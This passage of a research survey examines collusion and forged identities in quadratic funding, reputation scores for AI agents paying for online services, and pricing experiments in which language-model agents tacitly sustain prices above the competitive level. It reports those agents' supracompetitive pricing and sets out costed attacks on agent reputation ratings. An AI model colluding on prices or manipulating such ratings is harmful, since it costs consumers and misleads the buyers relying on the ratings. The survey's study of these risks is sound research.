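Scaling also weakens the case for quadratic funding even when donors are honest. Pasquini shows that donors who expect a smaller match give less than the efficient amount, and that the pool is no longer divided quite optimally among projects. *Economic games against imaginary altruistic robots* argues that choosing the scaling factor after the round, to spend exactly the whole pool, breaks the incentives in several ways.

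### A hundred real donors

If 100 real people, rather than 100 forged names, agree to give $1 each to a project and share the proceeds, the full subsidy is still $9,900 and the project still receives $2,000 from the capped pool. An identity check would admit all 100 people. Gitcoin's *WTF is Cluster Matching QF* gives the example of a company that tells four employees to donate to a project that benefits the company.

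The cap on the subsidy determines whether a cartel member gains by secretly keeping her dollar, as Buterin and colleagues expect her to. With a full subsidy, one missing dollar cuts the total from $10,000 to $9,801, so she saves $1 but her share falls by $1.99. The formula therefore discourages free-riding inside the cartel just as it does among the neighbours. In the capped example, her share falls by only about 33 cents, so she gains by cheating. Loose cartels are therefore likely to break up only where the subsidy is well below its full level and nobody can check who gave.

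Repeated rounds make cooperation easier. Pasquini studies project owners who back each other's projects. Suppose two owners have $100 each and the pool pays in full.

- If each gives $50 to both projects, each project gets (√50 + √50)² = $200, and each owner gains $100.
- If one owner gives half to each project while the other puts all $100 into his own, the second gains about $191 and the first loses $50.
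- If both keep their money at home, neither gains anything.

In a single round, each donor does better by keeping the money than by backing others. When the rounds continue indefinitely, the threat of losing future support can sustain the exchange. This can be tacit collusion, because it requires no agreement. Larger circles can also survive some cheating. In a circle of 25, backing the others is profitable if 20% of them reciprocate, or if about 60% do when the pool covers only a twentieth of the full subsidies.

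A similar trade works in quadratic voting. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers a programme in which voters cannot split their votes among wallets. Two voters who favour different projects, each with a budget of T, can divide their budgets equally between both projects. Each project then receives 2√(T/2) votes, which is √2 times the √T votes that one voter could give it alone.

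Donors can also coordinate without seeking any advantage. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that quadratic funding overspends when donors care about each other. Suppose each of the four neighbours counts the others' benefits at half the weight of her own. Each then gives $6.25 instead of $1, and the project gets (4 × 2.5)² = $100. At that level of funding, the software is worth only $80 to the four neighbours, so they would have been better off without the project. An AI agent that gave weight to everyone's benefit when spending its principal's money would cause the same problem.

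With a capped pool, the excess comes out of other projects. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, give an example in which one project benefits two people and another benefits a single person whose many friends donate for her sake. As the number of friends grows, her project takes the entire pool. A forged donor has the same effect as an extremely devoted friend. They conclude that natural coordination and a planned attack are mathematically the same, and that a formula should discount both.

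### Two ways to discount coordinated donors

A small round shows how such discounts work. Eight donors have $2 each. Four are colleagues, who each give $1 to project Red and $1 to project Blue. The other four are strangers, who each give $1 to project Green and $1 to a project that nobody else supports. The table shows the subsidies before any scaling.

| Rule | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
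| Ordinary quadratic funding | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| Pairwise discount, M = $1 | $4 | $4 | $6 |
| Group matching, with the colleagues as one known group | $0 | $0 | $12 |
| Group matching, with groups inferred from donations | $0 | $0 | $6 |

**The pairwise discount.** In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin starts from the fact that (√a + √b)² = a + b + 2√(ab). The subsidy is therefore a sum over pairs of donors, in which donors who give a and b to the same project generate 2√(ab). Four donors of $1 form six pairs worth $2 each, which gives the $12 in the first row. The proposal then treats shared giving as evidence that two donors are already coordinated:

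1. For each pair, add up √(ab) over every project that both supported. Call the total T.
2. Multiply the pair's subsidy by M/(M + T), where M is an amount that the organiser chooses.

Any two colleagues share two projects, so T = 2 and the formula cuts their subsidy to a third. Any two strangers share only Green, so T = 1 and the formula cuts their subsidy to half.

A pair of accounts can draw at most 2M, however much it gives. If M were $1, the two accounts that took 91% of the pool with $400,000 would have a full subsidy of less than $2. But n accounts can still draw up to n(n − 1)M, which grows roughly with the square of n. A forger can also shrink the discount by splitting the same money among more accounts. With M = $1, a $100 gift split evenly among 100 accounts has a full subsidy of $4,950, half the ordinary amount. Split among 1,000 accounts, it has a full subsidy of about $90,800,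 or 91% of the ordinary amount. Buterin suggests a lower M for accounts with weaker proof of identity, so the repair still depends on some way to tell people apart.

**Group matching.** *Beyond Collusion Resistance* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2022) proposes adding up the gifts within each social group before applying the subsidy formula. The four colleagues' gifts to Red would count as one gift of $4, which draws no subsidy. If an outsider gave Red another $1, the subsidy would be (√4 + √1)² − 5 = $4, compared with $20 under the ordinary formula.

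Their formula adds a second discount for ties between groups. When it compares two groups, it first takes the square root of a donor's gift if she shares any group with a member of the other one, so a $9 gift counts as $3. As a result, if all members of a known group give x each, the subsidy grows no faster than √x as x rises, whereas under ordinary quadratic funding it grows in proportion to x.

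The guarantee was hard to use. Miller and colleagues report that the groups in Gitcoin's data overlapped so much that the formula shrank every gift, and all projects received similar amounts. They dropped the extra square root, which also removed the guarantee. Gitcoin used the new version, alone or blended with the ordinary formula, in 32 of the 38 rounds after its introduction in late 2023.

The new version infers the groups from the donations:

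1. Everyone who gives to a project belongs to that project's group, with a weight equal to the share of her money that she gave it.
2. For every two groups, the formula counts only donors who belong to one and not the other.
3. It multiplies each of those donors' gifts by her weight, adds up each side, and takes the square root of the product of the two sums. Each pair of groups counts twice, once in each order.

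Red's group and Blue's group contain the same four people, so nobody is left to count and the subsidy is zero. Each stranger's second donation places her in a group of her own with a weight of one half, so her $1 to Green counts as 50 cents. Each pair of strangers generates a subsidy of 2 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = $1, so the six pairs generate $6.

Miller and colleagues simulated 25 donors in five groups, with a single project and unlimited subsidies. The new formula gave better results than ordinary quadratic funding at every level of mutual concern they tested, even when the groups were a poor guide to who cared about whom. But the simulated donors did not disguise their connections, so the result is little evidence of how the formula would perform against deliberate attacks.

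### Honest communities and disguised ones

If the four colleagues were strangers who had each studied the projects and independently liked Red and Blue, the records and subsidies would be the same. One organiser told Miller et al. that the formula had penalised donors who reached the same conclusion independently. A newcomer who gives to only one project also adds nothing to its subsidy, because she belongs to no other group that could count as a separate source of support.

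The pairwise discount is milder, but it also reduces support for, say, environmentalists who back the same ten projects. The defence in the discussion of Buterin's proposal is that close-knit groups can already coordinate and so need less help. That is reasonable for a family or a company, but it doesn't apply to strangers who have read the same evidence.

But conspirators can make themselves look different from one another. Gitcoin considered an earlier scheme that grouped donors only if they had supported exactly the same projects. Each conspirator could have given most of her money to the target and a few cents to a unique combination of other projects. With 20 projects in a round, more than 500,000 conspirators could all have appeared unrelated. Gitcoin rejected the scheme for this reason.

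The weights in the current version make it more expensive for conspirators to disguise their coordination. If each conspirator picks a different decoy project and gives it one cent for every dollar given to the target, they recover about 1% of the ordinary subsidy. If the decoy gifts are as large as the main ones, they recover half. But conspirators who also control the decoys get that money back, so the protection depends heavily on how carefully the organisers vet projects.

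Extra names are also less useful than before. Under the current formula, a project's full subsidy in a round with P projects cannot exceed P − 1 times the gifts to it, however many names gave them. But the formula doesn't limit the subsidy that large gifts can earn. Two accounts that each give $200,000 to a target and $200,000 to separate decoys would still earn the target a full subsidy of $200,000. The pairwise discount, by contrast, limits what each pair can gain from large gifts but leaves a large reward for extra names. Most Gitcoin rounds also cap each project's share of the pool.

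In *How Much Does Plural QF Reduce Collusion Compared to Normal QF?*, Miller raises another problem with formulas that use information about donors' backgrounds. Under the 2022 formula, a donor who reveals a new affiliation can reduce the effect of her own gift, so she has a reason to conceal the affiliation.

AI agents with similar preferences would push subsidies under these formulas toward their maximum. Suppose 100 people each have $1 to give to one of ten projects. If people choose for themselves and each project gets ten donors, the full subsidies total 10 × (10² − 10) = $900. If everyone delegates the choice to the same model and all the agents pick one project, the subsidy is 100² − 100 = $9,900, although nobody has colluded. Pasquini proves that, for given budgets, the total subsidy is largest when all donors divide their money in the same proportions.

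The pairwise discount with M = $1 would cut the $9,900 to $4,950, and the current group formula would cut it to zero. Zero may be right if the donations reflect the model's output instead of the judgement of 100 people, but it is wrong if all 100 wanted that project. The donation records are the same in both cases. A forger can instruct each agent to add a different decoy gift, while honest agents have no reason to vary their donations unless they know the formula. The discount could therefore penalize honest users of a popular model more than it penalizes someone trying to drain the pool.

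## Reputation scores: what theory allows and a test on payment data

New accounts help a cheat manipulate a reputation system in two ways. He can abandon an account with bad ratings and start again under another name, which Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) call whitewashing in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*. Or he can keep his account and use new ones to praise it, which they call phantom feedback. Phantom feedback resembles forged votes and donations, but whitewashing requires only one account at a time, so checking that nobody holds two accounts at once would not stop it.

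### What cheap names cost newcomers

Whitewashing helps a cheat only if people treat newcomers better than known cheats, so a community can prevent it by treating newcomers just as badly. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, prove that a large community can't do much better while new names are free.

In the model, a market pairs its participants at random in every round. Two honest partners get 1 point each. A participant who cheats an honest partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

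Suppose the market has 1,000 participants, and newcomers replace 100 of them after each round. If names are permanent, participants can keep one another honest by cheating only those who broke this rule in the previous round. But if new names are free, a cheat can take his extra point and return as a newcomer, whom everybody trusts.

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is a convention of paying dues. Veterans deal honestly with each other but sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it. The dues must be just large enough to make starting over unattractive:

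- A veteran who cheats an honest partner gains 1 point now.
- He has a 90% chance of still being in the market next round. Being a newcomer in that round must therefore be worth at least 1/0.9 = 1.11 points less than being a veteran.
- To create that gap, veterans have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. A newcomer then expects −0.05 points in his first round, while a veteran expects 1.06.

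Whenever a veteran cheats a newcomer, the pair earns 1 point in total instead of 2. With about 90 such meetings per round, the market loses about 53 of a possible 1,000 points, or 5%. In general, the loss is α/(2 − α), where α is the share of participants who leave each round. It rises to 14% if a quarter leave, so the problem is worse for agents that exist only for a short task. The proof covers turnover below 30%.

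If people never made mistakes, a community could avoid this loss by threatening to mistreat newcomers only after somebody had cheated. But in a large market somebody makes a mistake or causes trouble in nearly every round, so the punishment would hardly ever stop. Friedman and Resnick prove that under these conditions no stable convention produces appreciably more cooperation than dues do.

An entry fee could replace the dues without wasting anything, since the money only changes hands. But the same fee hurts poor participants more than wealthy ones, 100 times as much in one of Friedman and Resnick's examples. With the market's 10% turnover, a fee must lower a wealthy cheat's payoff by at least 1.11 points to deter him, so it lowers a poor participant's payoff by at least 111 points. An average stay of ten rounds is worth at most 10 points, so the poor participant won't join.

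Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. In each community, an intermediary certifies one name per person with a cryptographic signature it applies without seeing the name. Members refuse to trust any name that lacks the signature. In the model, this restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes, and nobody has to reveal their identity to other members. The intermediary still needs some proof of personhood to catch anyone who applies twice.

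### Why a score that is the same for everyone can be forged

Permanent names would stop whitewashing, but phantom feedback raises a separate problem about how to calculate scores. A reputation system can be drawn as a graph in which each account is a point and each arrow shows how much one account trusts another. A reputation function turns this graph into scores. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows and not on whose accounts they connect. Average star ratings and PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, are both symmetric.

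Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric function is safe against forged identities, except for trivial ones such as giving every account the same score. An attacker can exploit symmetry by copying the whole graph. In a community of 500 accounts, he creates 500 fakes that rate one another exactly as the real accounts do. The copy of the most trusted account has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so a symmetric function must give both the same score. The attacker now owns an account tied for first place that no real participant has rated. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version in which the attacker may add only one account.

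The copying attack fails if each participant calculates scores from her point of view. The attacker can copy her account too, but her calculation starts from the real account, and none of its arrows lead into the copy.

Maximum flow is a score of this type. It treats each arrow as a pipe whose capacity is the trust it represents, and measures how much trust could flow from the viewer to the account she wants to rate. Suppose Vera is choosing between shops H and R.

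- Vera trusts Fay with 2 units and Gus with 3.
- Fay trusts shop H with 2.
- Gus trusts shop H with 2 and shop R with 1.

Two units can reach H through Fay and another two through Gus, for a flow of 4. Only one unit can reach R. The owner of R now adds fake raters, each of whom trusts R with 10 units.

| Fake raters | Number of raters, H | Number of raters, R | Flow from Vera to H | Flow from Vera to R |
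|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,001 | 4 | 1 |

The fakes add nothing to the flow because Vera's trust can reach them only if R vouches for them, and that trust has already passed through the one-unit pipe from Gus. To improve its score, R has to win over a real person whom Vera trusts, directly or through others. If it fools Fay into trusting it with 1 unit, its flow rises to 2. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains that some identity checks apply the same principle to friendships.

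Maximum flow prevents R from raising its own score with fake accounts. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say it also protects the ranking, but Loiseau says it doesn't. The example supports Loiseau. Gus has a score of 3, behind H's 4. If he moves his recommendation of H to a second account that nobody trusts, H's score falls to 2 and Gus overtakes it. According to Loiseau, a method called PathRank protects both scores and rankings. It ranks accounts by their shortest path from the viewer, and any account whose shortest path runs through Gus already ranks below him. However, PathRank ignores how many people vouch for an account.

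Stannat and colleagues raise the more practical objection that any number of fakes can use the same trust. If R vouches for 1,000 fakes, each has a flow of 1 from Vera, even though Gus vouched for R only once. None of the fakes outranks R, but in a file-sharing network where users serve anyone with a decent score, together they could claim 1,000 times as much service as one fake could. *MeritRank* (2022) also finds that flow-based scores are open to Sybil attacks.

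### Ratings built from agents' payments

In 2011, Post, Shah and Mislove applied maximum flow to online marketplaces with a system called Bazaar. It approves a purchase only if the flow between buyer and seller, through a network of past transactions, covers the price. *Anduin*, by Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at Circle Research (2026), adapts this idea to AI agents that choose and pay for online services. Circle Research is part of the company that issues USDC, a token worth one dollar.

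The payment data come from x402, a protocol that lets a web server answer a program's request with a price and lets the program pay automatically, mostly in USDC. The data cover 66 million payments on 16 blockchains over 157 days, from March 23 to August 26, 2026. About 163,000 buyers paid 50,000 providers a total of $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

At these prices, paying somebody to check the quality of each purchase makes little sense. Voluntary ratings are scarce, with fewer than 4,000 posted under a common standard for agent registries, and providers can rate their own services. But every payment is recorded on a public ledger, so Ramji and colleagues use payments instead of ratings.

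Their graph has buyers on one side and providers on the other. A line connects a buyer to each provider she has paid, with a weight based on the amount. To rate a provider that a buyer has never used, Anduin follows routes with three steps:

1. It goes from the buyer to a provider she has already paid, called a known provider.
2. It goes from the known provider to another customer of that provider, called a co-user.
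3. It goes from the co-user to the provider under consideration.

An attacker can't forge the first step, because he can't spend the buyer's money. Forging the second step costs him real money, because his fake buyers become co-users only by paying the buyer's known providers. That cost holds only if he controls none of those providers, as Ramji and colleagues assume. Forging the third step costs him only transaction fees, because his fake buyers pay his own provider.

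They compare three ways of adding up the routes. In one of their examples, a buyer has paid a known provider $4. One co-user has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a new one, and a second co-user has paid each provider $1.

- Under maximum flow the new provider's rating is 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4.
- The summation rating calculates the flow through each co-user separately and adds the results, for 4 + 1 = 5.
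- The amplified rating doubles the buyer's $4 to $8 because two co-users lead to the new provider, and then lets them share it. The first co-user can carry all of it, so the rating is 8.

Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three methods, an attacker's rating cannot exceed the amount his fakes have paid to the buyer's known providers, because everything that flows to his provider must pass through those payments. If his fakes spend $100 in total on those providers, his rating is at most 100, whether he has ten fakes or ten thousand. Splitting money among more accounts therefore gains him nothing, unlike in quadratic voting or quadratic funding.

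### How accurate the ratings are and what they cost to manipulate

To test accuracy, Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from the 90 days before June 21, 2026 and compared them with what buyers did over the next 30 days. For 813 buyers, the first new provider in that period was an established one, with at least two earlier customers. These buyers had an average of 381 candidates to choose from, and the researchers tested whether a rating ranked the buyer's actual choice first.

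They then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put his own provider at the top of all 813 lists. The buyers had spent $41,331 in total.

| Rating | Buyers whose next choice came first | Cost of first place on all lists | Cost as a share of buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage (number of payments received) | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Total spending by co-users | 12.1% | $0.02 | Almost 0% |
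| Collaborative filtering (number of co-users) | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11% |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10% |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |

The amplified rating does slightly better, at 23.6%, if it uses the logarithm of the amount each buyer paid. That is far above the 3.7% for usage, but it beats collaborative filtering by only about three buyers out of 813. Anduin's main advantage is that manipulating it costs 23 times as much.

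An attacker could enter the top 25 by usage for $310. Usage looks even safer than that in the table because overtaking the busiest provider would take 12.8 million payments. Maximum flow is fairly expensive to manipulate, but it is nearly useless for choosing a provider because it left several candidates tied for 78% of buyers.

The best accuracy and the 20% cost come from different versions of the amplified rating. Ramji and colleagues calculated attack costs only for the version that counts dollars and fees, which has an accuracy of 22.8%. The logarithmic version is probably much cheaper to attack, because each additional dollar from the same buyer counts for less, as under quadratic voting. A genuine co-user who has paid $100 to each provider counts for at most log(101). An attacker could exceed that with 21 fake buyers who each pay the known provider 25 cents, for a total of about $6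 including fees.

### Small budgets and colluding providers

Twenty percent of buyers' spending is a small sum because these buyers spent so little. Attacking all 813 buyers would cost about $10 per buyer. The 79 largest buyers accounted for 91% of the spending, and an attacker could reach the top of their lists for $5,490. Doing the same for the other 734 buyers would cost $2,769, or less than $4 each. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, but first place on its list would cost $291, or 2.3% of that.

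The cost of an attack depends on how much buyers have spent in the past, but the attacker's gain depends on how much those buyers could lose. Someone selling one-cent data lookups might never earn back the $4 cost of an attack from a small buyer. But an attacker who wants a large buyer's agent to install malicious software could find $291 well worth paying.

The real cost may also be lower than these figures. The attacker's payments to known providers buy actual services, so if he needs those services anyway, he can route his normal purchases through fake buyers and pay little more than the extra fees. After paying for first place, he can also take the next 24 places cheaply. Anduin calculates each provider's rating separately, so the same fake buyers can pay 24 more providers that he owns and give them all the same score. This is the shared-trust problem that Stannat and colleagues describe.

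Costs fall much further if a known provider cooperates with the attacker. Suppose a buyer has paid such a provider $5. A fake buyer can also pay it $5, secretly get the money back, and raise the attacker's summation or amplified rating by up to 5 points for a few cents in fees. A hundred fake buyers can raise it by up to 500 points. Maximum flow limits this gain because the total flow through that provider can't exceed the real buyer's $5, but it is also the least helpful rating for choosing a provider.

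As with other collusion, an identity check would not help. The attacker could become a known provider by selling the buyer something useful. A one-cent sale would help him little and a larger one would help him more, because each fake can add only about as much as the buyer paid.

### Newcomers and dissatisfied customers

A buyer who has never paid anyone has no known providers, so Anduin cannot rate anything for her. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list, which means trusting whoever curates it. Anduin also cannot rate a new provider until a co-user tries it. Honest new providers may have to cut their prices to attract that first customer, which is one form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe.

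Buyers with a useful history are a small minority in this market. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days. The 813 test buyers were therefore unusually persistent, and the results are weak evidence about other buyers.

The accuracy test also measures what buyers chose, which may differ from what served them well. A payment raises a swindler's rating as much as a good provider's. The proof that ratings cost money assumes that no honest co-user has paid the attacker, on the grounds that such a payment would reflect genuine service. But honest users also pay swindlers, and each victim can make a swindler look more trustworthy to other customers of the same known providers. The swindler gains nothing from whitewashing here, because he has no bad ratings to escape.

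Repeat purchases are better evidence of satisfaction than a single purchase. In 51% of buyer–provider pairs the buyer paid only once, and the record doesn't show whether she was disappointed or needed nothing more. When Ramji and colleagues weighted each pair by the number of separate days with a payment, the amplified rating ranked the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers, their best result with the 90-day window. They left this version out of the main cost comparison because they could not put a dollar price on waiting. Waiting is a weak defence against someone with many wallets, because a thousand wallets can each build up a month of history in the same month.

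Some of the payments may be forgeries. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but a payment between two wallets controlled by the same operator looks like an ordinary sale on the ledger. The 813 buyers could therefore represent fewer than 813 principals, and some of the choices that the ratings predicted may have been operators paying themselves.

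## Tacit collusion in pricing: experiments with learning algorithms and language models

Economists have studied tacit collusion like that of Pasquini's project owners most closely among sellers, because a researcher who sets the rules of a test market can calculate the prices that competition would produce. In the experiments below, separate programs set prices and cannot message one another. The results may or may not carry over to votes.

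### Why a high price can last without an agreement

In the usual test market, two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 per unit to supply. Each period, both sellers set their prices at the same time, and buyers choose one of the products or buy nothing. The first seller sells 100w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + 1) units, where wᵢ = e^(4(2 − pᵢ)) shrinks quickly as seller i's price pᵢ rises, and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing.

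Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, $1.47, neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. The monopoly price, $1.93, is what a single owner of both products would charge.

| Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $33.8 | $33.8 |
| $1.66 | $1.93 | $41.2 | $20.0 |

If the market opened only once, a seller who expected his rival to charge $1.93 would cut his own price to $1.66. Repeated sales change that incentive if each seller charges $1.93 for as long as the other does, and $1.47 forever after any cut.

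- A cut gains the seller about $7.4 in the current period.
- It costs him about $11.5 in every later period.
- He therefore keeps the high price if a dollar in the next period is worth at least 39 cents to him now.

This weight on the next period is called the discount factor, and many of the experiments set it at 0.95. The threat works only if the rival notices the cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion as (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)). Here D, C and N are the profits from cutting, colluding and competing, and ρ is the chance that the rival detects a cut. If the rival detects only one cut in ten, the minimum in the example rises from 0.39 to 0.87.

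The theory shows which prices can last, but not which one the sellers will reach. The same patient sellers could also settle at $1.47 or at many prices in between. Economists once found this somewhat reassuring, because sellers who cannot talk would struggle to settle on the same high price.

### Learning programs and their critics

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) tested whether simple programs would also struggle to collude. The programs used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table with a score for each price it could charge after each pair of prices in the previous period.

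1. The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random to explore.
2. It adds the profit it earned to the discounted value of the best score now open to it.
3. It moves the score of the price it charged part of the way towards that sum, typically by 15%.
4. It explores less and less as time goes on.

Pairs of pricing programs reached prices well above the competitive level, even though they had no instructions to cooperate and began with no knowledge of the market. When one program cut its price, the other punished the cut, and both then returned to the high price. The theory of tacit collusion describes this pattern.

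Critics doubted that every such result involved a threat to punish price cuts. Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) showed that prices can look collusive because the programs explored too little. A program that stops experimenting early may stay at a high price because it hasn't learned that a lower one earns more. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) found that the outcome depends on the program's design, especially on whether it also learns what the prices it did not charge would have earned. This matters in practice because a better program could profit by undercutting a rival that is merely stuck, but a rival that punishes price cuts would make undercutting unprofitable.

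Another objection is that training takes too long. Researchers commonly treat a Q-learner as finished when its preferred prices have not changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. That is 274 years if it sets one price a day, and more than 11 years if it sets one an hour.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, provide newer evidence on both objections. They paired seven standard learning programs in every combination for 10 million periods, in a harsher market where all buyers go to the cheapest seller. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended near the competitive price. Pairs reached it within 10,000 periods when both programs could work out what every other price would have earned, but the median was 600,000 when neither could. Prices can therefore stay high for a long time while programs are still learning to compete. This result does not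 overturn that of Calvano and colleagues, because Q-learning was not among the seven programs and the products in their market were not identical.

### Language models in the same market

A language model does not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received up to 100 periods of market history and its own notes from the previous period, then set a price. It never saw the demand formula.

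The market was run 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first ended with a warning against actions "which undermine profitability", and the second with the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices exceeded the competitive level under both prompts but were much higher under the first, sometimes above the monopoly price.

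The agents often wrote in their notes about avoiding a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing worry about a price war, and ran the market again. Prices were significantly higher in the reruns.

The evidence for punishment is weaker. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period under the first prompt, and by about a fifth of a cent under the second. Punishment this mild would not deter a seller who understood it. However, these figures come from ordinary price movements, and the agents might have reacted more strongly to a sudden large cut.

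Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same prompts and a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second. The wording therefore affected both models, but GPT-4 agents overcharged under either prompt, while DeepSeek agents given the second one mostly competed.

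### What the agents see and what advice they get

The information an agent receives can matter as much as its prompt. Bichler and colleagues set up Gemini 3 Flash in two ways. In one, the model received the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a price in every period. In the other, it received only a summary of how its own past prices had performed and gave a probability for each of 21 prices. A program then used those probabilities to draw prices for the next 25 or 50 periods.

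In the market where the cheapest seller gets all the buyers, consumers got 15% of the gains from trade when two agents had the full history and 95% when they had summaries. Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, with five runs for each change. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each roughly halved the markup over the competitive price. This fits the theory, because a seller needs to see a rival's price cut to punish it.

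Companies also increasingly let a model rewrite its own prompts. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested this with pairs of GPT-5.2 agents selling in four practice markets of 30 periods each. After every round, a model read the records and revised a page of advice for both agents. Its instructions prohibited using the advice to pass secret information.

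After three rounds, total profit had not changed significantly, but prices had become steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level (p = 0.03). The pattern also held in four markets the optimiser had not seen.

It is less clear whether the advice taught collusion. The second version recommended raising prices along with a competitor's while keeping a stable discount, which helps two sellers raise prices together. According to the third, the best profits often come from pricing below the market leader, but two sellers cannot both do that. Tian's evidence that optimisation makes pricing steadier is stronger than the evidence that it makes sellers collude. One optimiser also wrote the advice for both sellers, which would happen to real competitors only if they shared a supplier.

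### Does mixing different agents break collusion?

If collusion depends on agents thinking alike, a market with varied agents should be safer. Keppo and colleagues tested several kinds of variety among agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. They ran each market ten times. Each run lasted up to 1,000 periods but ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row.

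| The two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| A patient agent and one told to care only about current profit | $1.62 | 10% |
| An agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model (32 and 14 billion parameters) | $1.78 | 21% |
| An agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
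| An agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |

Differences between the two sellers in patience, information and type of program all lowered prices. A difference in model size did not lower them, although the sellers took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one to follow.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) varied the supplier of the model instead. It used the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Four sellers competed for 200 periods, and each combination ran 20 times. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. The collusion index in the table is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

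| Four sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 of 20 |
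| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Gemini and Claude together came closer to the monopoly profit than either did alone, while the market with one of each model was close to competitive. On Lee's main test, no single mix differed significantly from the single-model markets of its component models after correction for multiple comparisons, so the overall pattern is more informative than the result for any one mix. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) also found that pairing models from different suppliers did not reliably disrupt collusion in a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices.

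The two main studies conflict less than they appear to. When Keppo and colleagues gave sellers different levels of patience or different information, they changed what a seller could gain from a high price or what it could detect, and the theory predicts that either change will weaken collusion. Lee gave all sellers the same goal and information and changed only the model. Keppo and colleagues' closest test to this paired models of different sizes, and prices barely changed.

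Both studies also found that one erratic kind of seller can keep prices from settling. This was the Q-learner in Keppo and colleagues' study and GPT in Lee's. Unsettled prices can still be high. Markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers settled in only one run of 20, but their average price was at the monopoly level.

Keppo and colleagues found prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level with three, four and five patient agents, and concluded that five sellers do not sustain collusion. These percentages understate the markup because they all use the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five, so the agents' prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level. The three agents averaged $2.00, the monopoly price for three sellers. The five agents never settled,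 but even the lowest of their five prices was well above the competitive price.

### Threats or inertia

Lee recorded how each model reacted to being undercut, and the results resemble the critics' account of programs that stop exploring. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50. Prices generally fell during the first 30 periods and then barely changed. After that, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller only 18%. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at $3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

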